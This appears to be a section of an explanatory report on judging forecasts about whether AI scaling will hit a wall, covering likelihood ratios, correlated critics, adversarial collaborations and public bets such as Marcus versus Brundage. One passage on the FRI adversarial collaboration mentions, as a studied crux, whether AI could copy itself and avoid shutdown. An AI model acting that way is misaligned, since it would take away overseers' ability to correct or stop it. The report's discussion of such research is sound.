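Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader starts with a 30% belief that there is a wall, which is odds of 0.43. A long-standing critic of LLMs would announce a wall with a probability of 0.95 if there were one and 0.80 if there weren't. The critic's announcement therefore multiplies the odds by 1.19, to 0.51, and raises the reader's belief to only 34%. A scaling proponent might announce a wall with a probability of 0.30 if there were one and 0.05 if there weren't. The proponent's announcement would multiply the original odds by 6, to 2.57, and raise the belief to 72%.

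The same numbers show what the reader should think if either forecaster denies that there is a wall:

| Statement | Probability if there is a wall | Probability if there is none | A belief of 30% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic announces a wall | 0.95 | 0.80 | 34% |
| Critic denies one | 0.05 | 0.20 | 10% |
| Proponent announces a wall | 0.30 | 0.05 | 72% |
| Proponent denies one | 0.70 | 0.95 | 24% |

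A critic with a strong stake can still be very informative, but mainly when conceding something. For example, Judea Pearl admitted that LLMs get around his restriction on learning about causes.

Readers can estimate some of these probabilities from a forecaster's record. If a critic announced a wall four of the last five times that models went on improving, 0.80 is a reasonable guess at the probability that the critic will announce one the next time there is none. The probability that the critic would announce a real wall is harder to estimate, because nobody has yet confirmed a lasting one. Readers also have loyalties, and someone who dislikes the critics can make their forecasts irrelevant by setting both probabilities to 0.95.

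If the scaling proponent has left to start a company that sells an alternative, the probability that they would announce a wall when none exists might rise from 0.05 to 0.20. The likelihood ratio then falls from 6 to 1.5, and the reader's belief rises only to 39%. Even a genuine statement against interest can be mistaken, as Jerome Pesenti's was in 2019.

### Ten critics from one school

Suppose ten critics announce a wall, each with the ratio of 1.19. Multiplying the odds by this ratio ten times, which would raise a belief of 30% to about 70%, is correct only if the critics' opinions are independent of one another given whether the wall exists. Ten critics who trained in the same tradition and rely on the same argument are more like one critic heard ten times. If they would always agree, the belief should rise only to 34%, however many of them speak. If they belong to three schools that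 reach their opinions separately, it should rise to about 42%.

Scaling proponents from one company have the same problem. If ten employees say scaling has hit a wall after seeing the same disappointing internal test, treating them as independent would multiply the odds by six for each employee, or by about 60 million in total, because of a single result.

Readers don't need to consider a forecaster's stake when they can check the argument itself. Anyone can check Minsky and Papert's proof about parity, so their hostility to perceptrons has no bearing on whether it is valid. Lawsen was right to object to the unsolvable river-crossing puzzles, even though he meant his reply as a joke.

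Experiments need slightly more care, because a stake can influence which results a researcher publishes. If a model fails on 5% of questions, a critic who tries 20 has a 64% chance of finding at least one failure. That failure proves that the model can fail but is little evidence of how often it does. Another researcher can estimate the failure rate by testing a random sample of questions, again without knowing the critic's motives.

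### Adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together on a study or a set of forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt from April and May 2023 that brought together 11 people who were very worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation) by 2100 and 11 who weren't. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried group were experts recommended mostly by people in the effective altruism movement, including staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

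Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Each side learned to summarise the other's arguments well, but their estimates of the risk hardly converged. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to give the risk more attention after GPT-4.

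The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds, and expected most of them to be settled by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. FRI calculated that learning the answer would, on average, shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. Progress in many ordinary AI abilities was an even weaker crux.

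The two groups disagreed about the danger of AI but gave similar forecasts of its capabilities, which are closer to the subject of this report. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88%. They differed on whether theoretical arguments with many steps are a good guide to the future, and the sceptics were more inclined to assume that the world changes slowly. Such general attitudes can sustain a disagreement even when neither side has money or a career at stake. Another informative crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds, which is a further reason not to treat the views of one group's members as independent evidence.

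Scientists who have tried adversarial collaboration in other fields mostly speak well of it. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed 29 people from 13 projects. About 34% said they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% gave more complicated answers. Most thought the work was harder than usual but of higher quality. However, everyone who replied came from a project that had finished or nearly finished, so the survey probably makes the method look more successful than it is.

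Adversarial collaborations often turn a dispute over who is right into a more precise description of when each side is right. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (Bowes, 2025) tested three rival hypotheses about political ideology and reluctance to change one's beliefs, in two studies with 6,181 participants in the United States. According to its title, the answer "depends on the question".

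Agreeing on a test can also make the test less relevant. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which comes from a collaboration between proponents of rival theories of consciousness, notes that theories in a young field may not address the same questions. Researchers then need extra assumptions to derive a prediction from every theory, and may settle for an experiment on a minor point. LeCun and Sutton would face this difficulty if they designed a test together. A test of whether a machine can predict video would suit LeCun's theory, but Sutton's approach could fail it and he could still hold that a machine has to learn from the results of its own actions.

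### Tests agreed in advance

Two forecasters can avoid some of these difficulties by stating probabilities for an event that others will judge. In the early 2020s, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about how abruptly AI would improve. They compared forecasts of whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Both thought it unlikely, but Christiano gave it a chance of less than 8% and Yudkowsky more than 16%. LLMs reached that standard in July 2025, so Yudkowsky had given the correct outcome at least twice the probability that Christiano had. Although the result was clear, a ratio of two would raise an undecided person's confidence in Yudkowsky's view only from 50% to 67%.

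The choice of procedure can matter as much as the choice of event. *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?* recommends trials in which supporters of each therapy plan and supervise its delivery, so that no therapy is delivered half-heartedly. The AI equivalent is to let each side prepare its own system. Preparation can greatly affect the result, as GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores with two different harnesses showed. If the two sides agree on a benchmark but not on a harness, both could claim to have won.

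### Bets

A bet gives forecasters something to lose if they are wrong. In December 2024 Gary Marcus made one with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI after six years. They list ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027; otherwise Marcus wins.

- Ordinary adults can do something like four of the tasks: following a new film, answering questions about a new novel, writing short biographies without inventing anything, and learning almost any new video game within hours.
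- Two require an expert's ability: writing persuasive legal briefs without invented cases, and producing over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for someone who isn't a programmer.
- Four are at the limits of human ability: writing books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, writing screenplays worthy of an Oscar, making discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, and translating mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

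If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses, and if Marcus loses, he gives $2,000 to one that Brundage chooses. At these odds, Brundage should accept only if he thinks he has at least a 91% chance of winning. If the tasks were equally difficult and independent, that would require AI to have about an 89% chance of completing each one. Marcus could sensibly accept even if he thought he would probably lose, so the odds are little evidence of his confidence, as stated in a note added to the terms.

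Both men have also promised to donate their money whoever wins, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity and mainly risks his reputation. A panel that both men accept will judge the result, which may take months. The judges can count a task as feasible if somebody could get AI to do it at modest cost, for example with $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, even if nobody has tried. This is fair to Brundage, because companies may have no reason to attempt some of the tasks, but it gives the judges a great deal of discretion, as does deciding what deserves a Pulitzer.

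The bet was still open in late 2026. Rapid progress on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 makes the video game task look more achievable than it did in 2024. But even if AI did all six easier tasks, Brundage would still need two of the hardest four. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave Marcus an 83% chance (*Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*), but a forecast that old is weak evidence of his chances now. And if Marcus won because AI did only seven of the tasks, that wouldn't show that deep learning had reached a wall.

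Marcus also offered to bet against Elon Musk's guess that AI would be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025. Marcus writes in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* that the investor Damion Hankejh then offered to raise the stake to $10 million. An offer like this is weaker evidence of confidence than a bet, because the person making it risks no money unless the other person accepts.

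A bet on an official statistic needs less judgement to settle. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes a bet on whether American economic output per person, adjusted for inflation, will grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet $60,000 that it will, against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. The bet is worthwhile for MacAskill's side if they think the chance is just over 20%, so the two sides may disagree less than the stakes suggest. The outcome would also be poor evidence about scaling, because 15% growth could come from a method that replaced LLMs, and regulation or electricity shortages could keep growth slow even if LLMs had no technical limit.
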